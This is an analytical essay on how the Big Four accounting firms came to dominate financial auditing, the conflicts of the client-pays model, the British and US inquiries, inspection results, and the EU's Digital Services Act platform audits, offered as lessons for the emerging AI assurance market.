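# The Big Four's dominance of financial auditing as a warning for AI assurance

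## How four firms came to audit most large companies, and what the warning says

The Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) audit most large listed companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Their dominance has drawn official inquiries in the United States and Europe, and critics now treat it as a warning for AI assurance. AI assurance means testing, auditing or certifying AI systems, or the organisations that build or use them, for someone who must rely on the result. The market for it is young, and the Big Four already sell in it. Some of the critics' complaints are about how few auditors there are and others are about who chooses and pays them, so fixing one problem may not help with the other.

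### What an audit is and who pays for it

Assurance is an outside party's stated conclusion on whether something meets given criteria, and a financial audit is the most familiar kind. A company's managers prepare accounts of what it earned, owns and owes. An outside accountant then tests a selection of the records, questions the managers' estimates and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present a fair picture. US securities law requires the auditor to provide "reasonable assurance", according to *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), a study by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. The phrase means a high but not absolute level of confidence. A careful auditor can still miss a well-hidden fraud, and a clean opinion does not guarantee that the company will survive.

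Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors. Shareholders had handed their money to professional managers and needed a way to hold them to account. The statutory audit, which the law now requires, serves a much wider public. Tens of millions of people in Britain depend on audits through their pensions, savings and jobs, according to the *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) by the CMA, the country's competition regulator, and most of them will never read an audit report.

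Under the client-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Shareholders formally vote on the appointment, but in a large company an audit committee made up of directors runs the selection. The CMA called such committees "only a partial solution". The auditor is supposed to be independent, meaning free from interests and relationships that could bias its judgement, yet the people whose figures it must challenge have a say in whether it keeps the work.

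A simple inequality captures the conflict. Suppose an auditor finds a doubtful figure and can either insist on a correction or let it pass. On money alone, leniency pays when

p × F < q × (A + C)

Here p is the probability that someone later detects the lapse, and F is the penalty if they do, counting fines, damages and lost reputation. The probability of losing the client if the auditor stands firm is q, and the audit and consulting fees at stake are A and C.

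In an invented example, a lenient auditor has a 5% chance of being caught and would face a £40 million penalty, so leniency has an expected cost of £2 million. Insisting on the correction carries a 30% chance of losing the client, whose audit fees over the coming years are worth £5 million, so insisting has an expected cost of £1.5 million. The auditor does better by insisting. If the firm also expects £4 million of consulting fees from the client over the same years, the expected cost of insisting rises to 30% of £9 million, or £2.7 million, and the auditor does better by being lenient.

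Lawmakers have tried to limit C. EU rules, which Britain also adopted, ban auditors from selling certain services to audit clients that are public-interest entities (PIEs), mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The rules cap other non-audit services to those clients, such as permitted consulting, at 70% of the average audit fee over three years. The invented firm could still sell £3.5 million of consulting under that cap. Being firm would then cost it £2.55 million, and being lenient would still be more profitable.

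The sum leaves out professional conscience, the individual partner's fear of losing a licence, and the number of auditors in the market. That number can indirectly favour either firmness or leniency. A client with few other firms to turn to is less likely to leave, which lowers q and so reduces what an auditor can expect to lose by being firm. But a regulator that fears losing one of a handful of firms may hold back on punishment, which lowers F and the expected cost of leniency.

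### From eight firms to four

Eight large international firms dominated auditing until the late 1980s. Two mergers in 1989 created Ernst & Young and Deloitte & Touche and left six. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998 to form PwC, which left five. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four. Andersen had audited Enron, then the seventh largest company in the United States, and had failed to reveal that Enron was misstating its profits. A court found Andersen guilty of destroying evidence. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but the firm had already collapsed.

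The CMA quotes a *Financial Times* writer who explained Andersen's failure at Enron by its fees, since it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Market concentration is not the usual explanation, and five large firms were competing for audits at the time. Andersen's collapse then made the market more concentrated.

Soon after the collapse, the Big Four audited over 78% of US public companies, and those companies made 99% of all public company sales, according to the GAO's *Public Accounting Firms*. The four firms have since lost much of their share of small companies but almost none of their share of large ones. The GAO found that their share of US companies with revenue below $100 million fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006, while their share of those with revenue above $1 billion stayed at 98%. Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues found in *The Landscape of Auditing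 in U.S. Capital Markets* that from 2003 to 2023 the Big Four's share of audit fees barely changed, while their presence among smaller-market issuers fell substantially.

The Big Four's market share therefore depends on what one counts. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026), a report from a data company, puts their share of "large accelerated filers", the US regulator's class for the biggest listed companies, at about 90%. Their share of all companies registered with that regulator was at most about half in 2024. CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Is the Busiest Among the Public Company Audit Firms* gives EY 971 of 6,607 registrants that year, Deloitte 900 and PwC 719, with KPMG below PwC. The four firms' share of fees was 69% in fiscal 2025, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), and their share of US companies' total market value is about 80%, according to Thomson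 Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Some of these American totals may treat the networks' foreign affiliates as separate firms, which would understate the networks' reach.

British and European figures show the same gap between the Big Four's share of companies and their share of fees. The British figures come from *Audit market and competition developments* (2025), an annual review by the FRC, the UK's audit regulator. The European figures come from the European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024). The FTSE 350 is an index of the 350 largest companies on the London market.

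| Market | Big Four share of companies | Big Four share of audit fees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all registrants | at most about 50% (2024) | 69% (fiscal 2025) | CPA Practice Advisor; Ideagen |
| UK, all PIEs | 60% (2024) | 91% (2024) | FRC |
| UK, FTSE 350 | 87% (2024) | 98% (2024) | FRC |
| EU, all PIEs | 59% (2021) | 86% (2021) | European Commission |

There is little sign of change among the largest UK companies. The Big Four audited 97 of the FTSE 100 in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026). Challenger firms have gained some ground in the FTSE 250, the next 250 companies by size. These are audit firms outside the Big Four that compete for large clients, such as BDO and Grant Thornton. The five largest challengers raised their share of FTSE 250 audits from around 13% in 2024 to nearly 18% in 2025,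 according to Umesh's *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline* (2026).

Economists often measure concentration, meaning how much of a market a few firms hold, with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one of the four disappeared and the others divided its clients equally, the score would rise to about 3,333. The FRC's rounded fee shares for the FTSE 350 in 2024 (PwC 27%, Deloitte 24%, KPMG 24%, EY 23%) give a score of about 2,410, close to that of four equal firms. US merger guidelines issued in 2023 class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

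### Why few firms can take on the largest audits

A multinational usually wants one auditor for its whole business. The Big Four have national firms in almost every country, and those firms are used to working together, while smaller competitors' networks are thinner. About 90% of the large US companies in the GAO's survey gave lack of capacity as a reason for not considering a smaller firm. Auditing a global bank also takes specialists, and a firm without such clients has trouble training or keeping them. The obstacle smaller firms named most often was finding staff.

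Reputation also works against newcomers, because directors who appoint a famous firm have less explaining to do if the audit goes wrong. Most companies in the European Commission's survey of audit committees sent their tender documents to selected firms instead of publishing them, and about a quarter of those sent them only to the Big Four. Liability is another barrier. Damages after a corporate collapse depend on what investors lost, not on what the auditor can afford, so one large lawsuit could put a mid-sized firm out of business. Over 70% of the midsize and smaller firms told the GAO that they were not seeking large public clients.

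That survey is old, and practitioners disagree about whether the market is becoming more concentrated. In *Is the world really running out of auditors?* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, the chief executive of Forvis Mazars, a challenger to the Big Four, says that the number of firms able to deliver large international audits is shrinking. The UK head of audit at Azets, another firm outside the Big Four, describes smaller firms taking on larger and more complex work.

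A large company may have fewer than four firms to choose from when it needs a new auditor. In Europe, rotation rules eventually force a company to drop its current auditor, and a second firm may be selling it consulting that an auditor isn't allowed to provide. That leaves two, and if one of the Big Four failed, it could leave one. This is why regulators worry about another collapse like Andersen's. The GAO concluded in 2008 that losing another large firm would further reduce companies' choice and might raise fees, and the CMA judged in 2019 that the British market was not resilient. The worry can also weaken enforcement, since a regulator can hardly threaten a firm with a penalty that might destroy it if the regulator is unwilling to let the firm fail.

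### The warning for AI assurance

Sellers of AI assurance include the large accounting networks, specialist AI-auditing companies, and testing and certification bodies that already inspect other products. Academic researchers also audit AI systems, sometimes without the developer's cooperation.

Demarigny (2024), in *Audit expansion and the 'butterfly effect'*, feared that this market would come to look like financial auditing. EU law now requires outside reviews of many things besides accounts, including the algorithms of the largest online platforms. Demarigny argued that a company that needs such a review will probably ask its existing financial auditor to do it, so it is "highly predictable" that the audit oligopoly will reappear in algorithm assurance. Few platforms buy these audits, and few firms can afford the investment needed to sell them, which weakens any incentive to compete on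 quality. He saw a high risk of "audit capture", in which an auditor serves the client's interests instead of those of the people who rely on the audit. He also feared contagion, where a scandal over a firm's audit of a bank's accounts, for example, could discredit its audit of a platform's content moderation.

Demarigny was a senior executive at Mazars, then the fifth largest auditor of PIEs in the EU, and his firm stood to gain from the new market structure he called for. But his figures on choice come from the Commission, which reported that 16% of audit tenders drew a single bid and another 59% drew only two or three.

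The wider warning, as critics of the Big Four put it, contains four claims that need separate evidence.

1. Few auditors means worse or dearer audits. With little competition, firms can raise prices or let quality slip without losing clients.
2. The client-pays model makes auditors lenient. This is the inequality above with C set to zero, and it applies to an AI developer that hires its own evaluator as much as to a company that hires its own accountant.
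3. Selling consulting to the same clients makes the leniency worse, because it adds C to what the auditor stands to lose.
4. Incumbents shape the rules to suit themselves. Regulators and standard-setters need technical advice, and the established firms have the most staff to give it. If the overseer ends up serving the industry that it oversees, the result is regulatory capture. In AI assurance, where many standards are still unwritten, early entrants could have more to gain from this than auditors of accounts do.

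Firms that audit public-interest entities (PIEs) earn most of their non-audit revenue from companies they do not audit, so the claim that consulting compromises their independence is easy to overstate. In the European Commission's *Closing keynote speech* (2025), a commissioner noted that these firms earn 67% of their revenue from non-audit services and said that this can raise concerns about independence. The Commission's breakdown for 2021 shows that 11% of revenue came from selling such services to companies the firms also audited, and 56% from selling them to other companies. Work for those other companies may draw a firm's attention and best staff away from auditing, but it gives the firm no direct reason to go easy on a particular audit client.

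The claim about the number of auditors can be false while the other three are true. A market with fifty AI auditors of equal size would have an HHI of only 200. But if each developer picked and paid its own auditor, a developer that disliked a strict one could try forty-nine others. That would raise q, and auditors would gain from leniency more often than if there were only four. If a regulator assigned and paid four auditors, they might be expensive, but they would have much less reason to please the companies they checked.

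## What inquiries and statistical studies found about fees, quality and capture

### Little choice but no clear rise in fees in the United States

The largest American companies have few auditors to choose from, but official evidence does not show that they pay much more as a result. After Andersen's collapse, Congress ordered a study from GAO, which reported in 2003 that the market was highly concentrated but still appeared competitive. GAO returned to the question in 2008 with a survey of 595 public companies and received 406 usable responses, a weighted response rate of 73%. Among large companies (the Fortune 1000), 82% said they had three or fewer possible auditors, and about 60% thought competition was insufficient. Of the 95 large companies that left a Big Four firm between January 2003 and June 2007, 88 went to another Big Four firm and seven to a midsize one.

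To see whether limited choice raised prices, GAO assembled fee data on over 12,000 companies for 2000 to 2006. Its main model had roughly this form:

log(fee) = company effect + year effect + b × HHI of the client's industry + other factors

The company effect accounts for lasting traits that make a particular client expensive to audit, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all clients at once. The other factors include the client's size, its losses and whether its auditor also had to check its internal controls, a duty that took effect in 2004. b measures the remaining link between fees and the concentration of the audit market in the client's industry.

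Companies in more concentrated industries did not generally pay higher audit fees. The exception was the largest companies, whose fees were about 0.5% higher in markets 10% more concentrated than average. That is about $16,000 for a company paying $3.16 million, the median fee among companies with revenue above $1 billion. By comparison, fees were about 45% higher for companies that had an internal-control audit.

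The model is weaker evidence on whether four firms are too few. The same four dominated most industries, so the model mainly compared industries where one of them was far ahead with industries where they were more evenly matched. If Andersen's disappearance raised fees everywhere, the year effect would have hidden the increase. GAO cautioned that its data could not show that fees were competitive overall. It also cited a 2004 study by Asthana and colleagues, who attributed a rise in the premium the largest firms charged to Andersen's exit. Sullivan later objected that they could not rule out a trend that had started earlier.

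GAO's evidence on audit quality was mostly opinion. Most people who commented thought audits had improved, and some credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened audit regulation after Enron. But GAO sent its company survey to audit committee chairs, who help choose the auditor and might also be satisfied with a lenient one.

GAO concluded that there was no compelling need for immediate action. It had considered breaking up the largest firms, capping their liability and making companies change auditors regularly, and found serious drawbacks in each. Under another proposal, insurers would have covered investors against losses from false accounts, and would have appointed and paid the auditors themselves to limit their own risk. Most of the people consulted opposed it, partly because it would radically change securities law and partly because insurers might not want the business.

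### The British remedies and their fate

The British inquiry was more critical. The CMA began its study in October 2018, months after the collapse of Carillion, a large construction and outsourcing company with a clean audit opinion. At the time, the Big Four carried out 97% of FTSE 350 audits. Companies in the index already had to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years, and many had changed auditor, but mostly from one Big Four firm to another. Quality was also a concern, as the FRC had judged that over a quarter of the FTSE 350 audits it inspected in 2017/18 needed more than limited improvements.

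The CMA blamed three features of the market: companies select their own auditors, few firms can take on the largest audits, and those firms earn most of their money from other work. More bidders alone would not stop companies from selecting their own auditors.

The CMA's first remedy was for the regulator to set standards for how audit committees choose and supervise auditors, and to check that committees put quality first. Companies would still choose their own auditors, and the CMA did not pursue the bolder idea of having an independent body appoint them. In 2023 the FRC published a weaker version of the remedy, a minimum standard for committees that companies may depart from if they explain why.

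Mandatory joint audit was the most disputed proposal. Two firms, at least one of them a challenger, would audit a company together and both sign the opinion. Challengers would gain experience of large clients without having to audit a multinational alone. The CMA would initially have exempted the largest and most complex companies, and any company that appointed a challenger as its sole auditor. Opponents said two auditors would duplicate work, raise fees and miss problems that each had left to the other. The government instead proposed a milder plan, in which a challenger would audit some of a company's subsidiaries, and kept a cap on the Big Four's market share as a fallback. Parliament never enacted the plan or the cap. Ministers may have abandoned the cap by the autumn of 2025, according to ICAEW's *Government letter reveals audit reform intentions* (2025).

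The third remedy, an operational split, would keep auditing and consulting in the same firm but give the audit practice its own management, accounts and pay. Audit partners would then have less to gain from their colleagues' consulting sales. The firms replied that auditors need tax and valuation specialists from the rest of the business, while some critics wanted a full break-up. This remedy got furthest, as the FRC published principles for the split in 2020 and the Big Four agreed, without a new law, to implement them by mid-2024.

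The CMA also wanted measures to limit the damage if a Big Four firm failed. The regulator would monitor the firms' health and could step in to keep a failing audit practice running, so that its clients did not all move to the other three. Such a rescue would have to be fast. According to GAO, many of Andersen's clients had left before its conviction. Britain has not passed the legislation that compulsory powers of this kind need.

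The wider reform depended on a new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, which an official review had recommended in 2018 to replace the FRC. Ministers accepted the idea in 2019, and a new government promised a bill in 2024 but dropped the plan in January 2026. McDougall (2026), in *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, gave three reasons: some of the measures would raise costs for business, audit quality had improved since Carillion, and parliamentary time was short. The minister still intended to give the FRC a proper statutory basis when time allowed. In *The government is wrong to ditch plans*, a commentary from the British think-tank the Institute for Government, Gill replied that better inspections could not make up for missing legal powers. For example, the FRC still cannot act to promote competition between auditors.

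The government retreated further on 30 November, when it dropped a separate plan to put the regulation of actuaries, which the FRC also oversees, on a statutory basis, according to Professional Pensions' *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (2026). Britain has never tried joint audits or a market-share cap, so its experience cannot show whether either would have worked.

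### Why statistical studies disagree about concentration and quality

Economists have compared more and less concentrated audit markets, with conflicting results. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) measured audit market concentration in American metropolitan areas and judged audit quality by accruals, the parts of reported profit that rest on estimates instead of cash received. An unusually large accrual can push a company's profit just past a target. They found that companies used accruals this way more often in cities with more concentrated audit markets, which suggests that auditors there tolerated more manipulation.

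Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) also compared American metropolitan areas, but counted restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Restatements were more likely where competition between auditors was stronger. That fits the client-pays inequality, because a company with many auditors nearby can more credibly threaten to leave a strict auditor. But a company restates only after someone finds the error, so a low count can mean errors went unnoticed.

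Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) compared 42 countries, separating the Big Four's combined market share from concentration among the four, which a single concentration figure combines. Big Four clients' reported earnings were of higher quality where the four together held more of the market, but of lower quality where one or two of them dominated the others. The study judged quality by accruals and by how readily companies reported losses.

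Markets that differ in this way can have almost the same HHI. A market split equally among the Big Four scores 2,500. If one of the Big Four instead holds 49%, the other three hold 5% each, and 36 small firms hold 1% each, the score is 2,512. By the reasoning of Francis and his colleagues, the second market should have worse audits, because the Big Four's joint share is only 64% and is unevenly divided among them.

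Gerakos and Syverson (2015) estimated how much American public companies would lose if one of the Big Four disappeared. They inferred how much companies value each auditor from the choices companies made, including those of Andersen's former clients, who had to find a new firm. They put the loss at more than $1 billion a year, not counting any rise in fees. This supports the worry about another collapse, but it measures what auditors are worth to the companies that hire them, which may value a lenient auditor much more than investors do.

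The studies disagree partly because of geography. A mid-sized company in Denver may choose between local offices, so the concentration of that city's audit market matters to it. A multinational chooses from the same few networks wherever its headquarters are, so city-level concentration is a poor measure of its options. The studies also use measures of quality that capture different failures.

A deeper problem is that companies and auditors choose each other. Officials at two of the Big Four told GAO that their firms had resigned from some audits because of risk or limited capacity. If a large firm drops its riskiest clients, its remaining clients will look better audited even if its work has not changed, and the smaller firms that take on the dropped clients will look worse. Researchers adjust for size, debt and losses, but they cannot adjust for everything an auditor knows about a client.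 None of these studies assigned auditors to companies at random, unlike a field experiment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Inspections show better audits in a market that is still concentrated

Inspectors look at the audit work itself. In the United States they work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. The PCAOB's headline deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The Big Four's combined rate fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections, whose results the PCAOB published in August 2026. The figures below come from Thomson Reuters.

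| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

These results count against a simple version of the warning, that a market dominated by four firms must produce poor audits. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It later rose to more than double its 2020 level, then fell again. Their share of large clients hardly changed in those years, so it cannot explain these changes. Audits might still have been better with more competition, but the two challengers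 did much worse than the Big Four, and a company that switched to one of them might have received a weaker audit.

British results show a similar gap. Of the 116 audits the FRC inspected, 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, according to CPIA (2026), a British body that studies audit policy. Only three needed significant improvement, down from ten. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that only half of the inspected audits outside the largest firms met the "limited improvements" standard. At the challenger firm BDO, seven of 14 met it, according to BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026).

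The improvement is not worldwide. Regulators in many countries pool their inspection findings on the six largest audit networks. The share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026).

A deficiency rate is not the share of companies that published false accounts. Inspectors identified no incorrect opinion in KPMG's eight deficient audits, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). But they had no direct access to the companies' books or managers, and often could not tell whether the accounts were wrong.

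The rate also doesn't describe a firm's audits as a whole. Of the 64 KPMG audits that inspectors reviewed, they chose 48 because those looked risky, and they reviewed only part of each audit. All eight deficient audits were among those 48, and none of the 12 chosen at random was deficient. Twelve audits are too few to prove much, because finding no deficient ones among them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true deficiency rate as high as 22%. The PCAOB also warns that its mix of audits changes, so results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

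The Big Four's latest improvement may also reflect a change in the inspector. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer put the odds that chance alone explains the improvement at one in 14,000, and noted that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. Since 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has cut the regulator's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Kramer suspects that board members or the SEC removed findings that staff had proposed, but concedes that he is speculating about a confidential process. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Thomson Reuters.

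### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

Firms have a strong interest in these scores, and KPMG once cheated to improve its own. In its 2014 inspections, KPMG received about twice as many adverse comments as its competitors. The next year it hired a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential documents with him and told his superiors which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to review. A former colleague at the PCAOB kept sending him information and later joined KPMG too. A third PCAOB employee, hoping for a job there, then supplied the lists of planned inspections for 2016 and 2017.

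KPMG received the 2016 list after it had signed its opinions but while it could still complete its files. Senior partners had staff re-examine the listed audits and strengthen the paperwork before the inspectors came. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that an audit was on the new list and reported the leak. The firm informed the regulators and dismissed several people, including its head of audit.

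In 2018 prosecutors charged five former KPMG employees, two of whom had come from the PCAOB, and one PCAOB employee. Some pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted two others of wire fraud. Prosecutors dropped the cases after an appeals court narrowed when a regulator's confidential information counts as property under the fraud laws. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which had also found that KPMG auditors cheated on internal training exams.

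The leak is good evidence that the prospect of a job with an audit firm can corrupt individual inspectors, but poor evidence that the industry controlled the PCAOB. KPMG stole the inspection plans because inspections were finding faults and the findings harmed the firm. It would have had little reason to steal them from a fully captured regulator. The movement of staff between regulator and firm also mattered more than the number of large auditors. Such movement can happen in a market of any size, though a job at a large firm may be more tempting when there are few of them.

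Concentration is more relevant to how severely the authorities punish a firm. In 2005 prosecutors charged 16 former KPMG partners over fraudulent tax shelters but agreed not to prosecute the firm if it paid $456 million and met other conditions, according to GAO. Officials would not say whether they had considered the effect of losing another large auditor. If they had, the agreement would be an example of the lower expected penalty that the client-pays inequality allows for.

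Former employees of the firms also hold senior posts at the regulators. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from EY. Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of decisions on EY's inspection report, though he has no evidence that they took part. In Britain, nearly 40% of the FRC's income comes from voluntary payments by the industry it oversees, according to Gill, which could give the industry leverage over the regulator. Yet ICAEW (2026), a professional body for accountants, said it was disappointed that the reform bill had been dropped and wanted the FRC to have all the tools it needed. The minister who dropped the bill cited the cost to business.

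## What happened when EU law required audits of online platforms

All of that evidence comes from audits of accounts, a practice with long-settled rules. The closest observed case for a new kind of audit is the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that since 2023 has made very large online platforms and search engines pay for a yearly independent audit. These audits cover services run by algorithms and check obligations that no auditor had checked before, and each platform chooses its own auditor. The parallel with AI assurance is not exact, because many DSA duties are administrative, such as publishing a contact address for the authorities, and an auditor can check them without looking at an algorithm.

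The hardest duties to audit are in Articles 34 and 35. A platform must identify the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The auditor then judges whether the platform complied, with the same reasonable assurance that a financial audit gives. Each duty gets a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative.

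### Who may audit a platform

FTI Consulting, a consultancy outside the Big Four, audited the social network X and restated the main independence rules in its declaration in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*. An auditor must not sell the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee cannot depend on the result. No firm may do a platform's DSA audits for more than ten years.

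These rules remove only some of the consulting fees that could tempt an auditor to be lenient. A firm could still sell tax advice to the platform it audits, for example, because that advice is unrelated to the audited matters. The ten-year limit will not force any of the first platforms to change auditor until about 2034.

A platform can also hire the firm that audits its accounts to do this audit. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, traced this permission to one sentence in a recital of the Commission's detailed audit rules. The sentence, added after the first draft, makes clear that the conflict-of-interest rules should not exclude a platform's financial auditor. They called it "a clear invitation" to the Big Four. The addition fits the claim that incumbents shape the rules, but the paper does not show who asked for it.

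EY, for example, audits the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google also appointed EY for the DSA audits of all five of its designated services (Search, YouTube, Play, Maps and Shopping) and kept the firm for the second round.

An auditor with both contracts has more to lose by being strict. In the invented example earlier, an auditor with £5 million of audit fees at stake did better by being firm. If it also has a £2 million platform audit, a 30% chance of losing both contracts raises the expected cost of firmness to £2.1 million. Leniency costs £2 million, so the auditor now does slightly better by being lenient, even though it sells the client no consulting.

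EY has not always been lenient with Google. In its 2025 audit of the Play app store, which Google (2025) published, EY gave a negative opinion because the store had materially breached some duties. But Google's managers conceded exceptions in their own statement of compliance, so EY did not have to contradict its client.

Britain's Online Safety Act gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, more control. Ofcom can require a report on a platform from a "skilled person" whom it names or approves. It expects to use this power mainly in serious cases, so the Act does not create a yearly audit market like the EU's.

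### Three possible futures and the firms that won the work

Terzis and colleagues described three possible futures for algorithm auditing. In the first, the Big Four dominate the field, absorb the start-ups that test AI models, and agree on methods and benchmarks with their clients. In the second, start-ups overtake the Big Four but come under pressure from their investors and commercial partners. In the third, universities, non-profits and open-source communities develop the methods, and auditors do not depend financially on the companies they audit. They did not estimate how likely each future was, but argued that the legal rules favoured the Big Four.

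The first round of audits, published in late 2024, most resembled the first future. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, a commentary from the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam. PwC did none. When the forecast was published in June 2024, the Big Four had already declared their interest and FTI had begun auditing X, so it was a fairly safe one. The count also doesn't show whether the large firms will buy up the start-ups.

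EY did at least nine of the 19 audits. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists it as the auditor of Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Snapchat, and it also audited Google's five services. If KPMG and Deloitte did four each, the HHI by number of audits was about 3,190, and any other split between them would make it higher. That compares with about 2,410 for audit fees in the FTSE 350. But 19 audits make a very small market, and Google alone accounts for five of them.

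Only two of those 19 services changed auditors in 2025. They were X and AliExpress, a marketplace that KPMG had audited, so Big Four firms kept at least 16 of the original 19. Four newer services published their first audits, bringing the total to 23 in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Big Four firms therefore audited at least 16 of the 23 services in the second round, or 70%. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025.

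The third round is still incomplete. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted on 1 December, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, that some documents had yet to appear. FTI again audited Pornhub, so the Big Four do not have the whole market, but a full count isn't possible until the remaining reports appear.

### What the auditors checked

In the first round of audits, auditors largely let the platforms define compliance. Where the DSA uses a vague word such as "promptly", an auditor has to decide what it means before testing anything. Holznagel found that EY's audit of Facebook copied the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" where one existed. For example, Facebook defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, barred EY from interpreting the law, and Holznagel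 found no case in which EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

The Commission's rules are partly responsible, since they require the platform to give the auditor the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel thinks these benchmarks should cover only how to measure compliance, because otherwise the auditor checks a platform against the platform's own reading of the law. His example is the duty to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version of this option did not stay switched on, but EY did not raise the problem.

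Testing was also limited. EY reported that it checked whether Facebook acknowledges complaints about illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and seeing that a receipt went out. Holznagel found no sign that auditors had sent platforms large numbers of complaints to see how they responded, as had happened under an earlier German law. Auditors also did not always agree on what they were testing. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms checked the rules on disclosing influencers' paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors had understood the duty differently.

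The biggest gap in the audits concerned algorithms. In its YouTube audit, EY gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how the algorithmic systems were designed, operated and monitored. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements, and EY repeated its statement for Google Play in 2025. EY did inspect code and documents for YouTube's recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees, and confirmed that the main factors matched those YouTube had published. This checked the accuracy of YouTube's description without testing whether the system promotes harmful videos.

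The 2025 results show more fully where auditors were willing to criticise platforms. The figures below come from KPMG, which is itself a DSA auditor.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to their complaint and how to contest it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Explain the main factors in recommender systems | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
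| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, which is evidence against the idea that auditors simply approve whatever their clients do. But a single breach is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Across all duties, only 6% of conclusions were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. Auditors were much harsher about late or incomplete notices, which are easy to check, than about systemic risks, where they would have to defend their own judgement. Professional caution or a wish to please the client could explain this pattern equally well.

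### Why auditors withheld conclusions

In the first round, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress all issued disclaimers of opinion on systemic risks, meaning that they gave no conclusion. The Commission was investigating all four platforms on that subject. EY's audit of Facebook left out 14 obligations in total, and KPMG's audit of TikTok left out six.

This was in line with a position paper from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. According to Albert, the group advised that auditors should often give no conclusion on whether a platform met a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over that duty.

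The stated reason is that the Commission may have documents the auditor has not seen, which could change the auditor's conclusion. Holznagel replies that the DSA tells auditors to assess compliance and contains no exception for open investigations. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the platform had not kept anything from it. An open investigation still suggests that contrary evidence may exist, but an auditor could report the investigation and give a conclusion based on the evidence it has.

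Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability. If an auditor approves a platform's conduct and the Commission later condemns it, the auditor could face a lawsuit or professional discipline. The worry is reasonable for a firm, but it makes the audit least informative on the points that most concern regulators.

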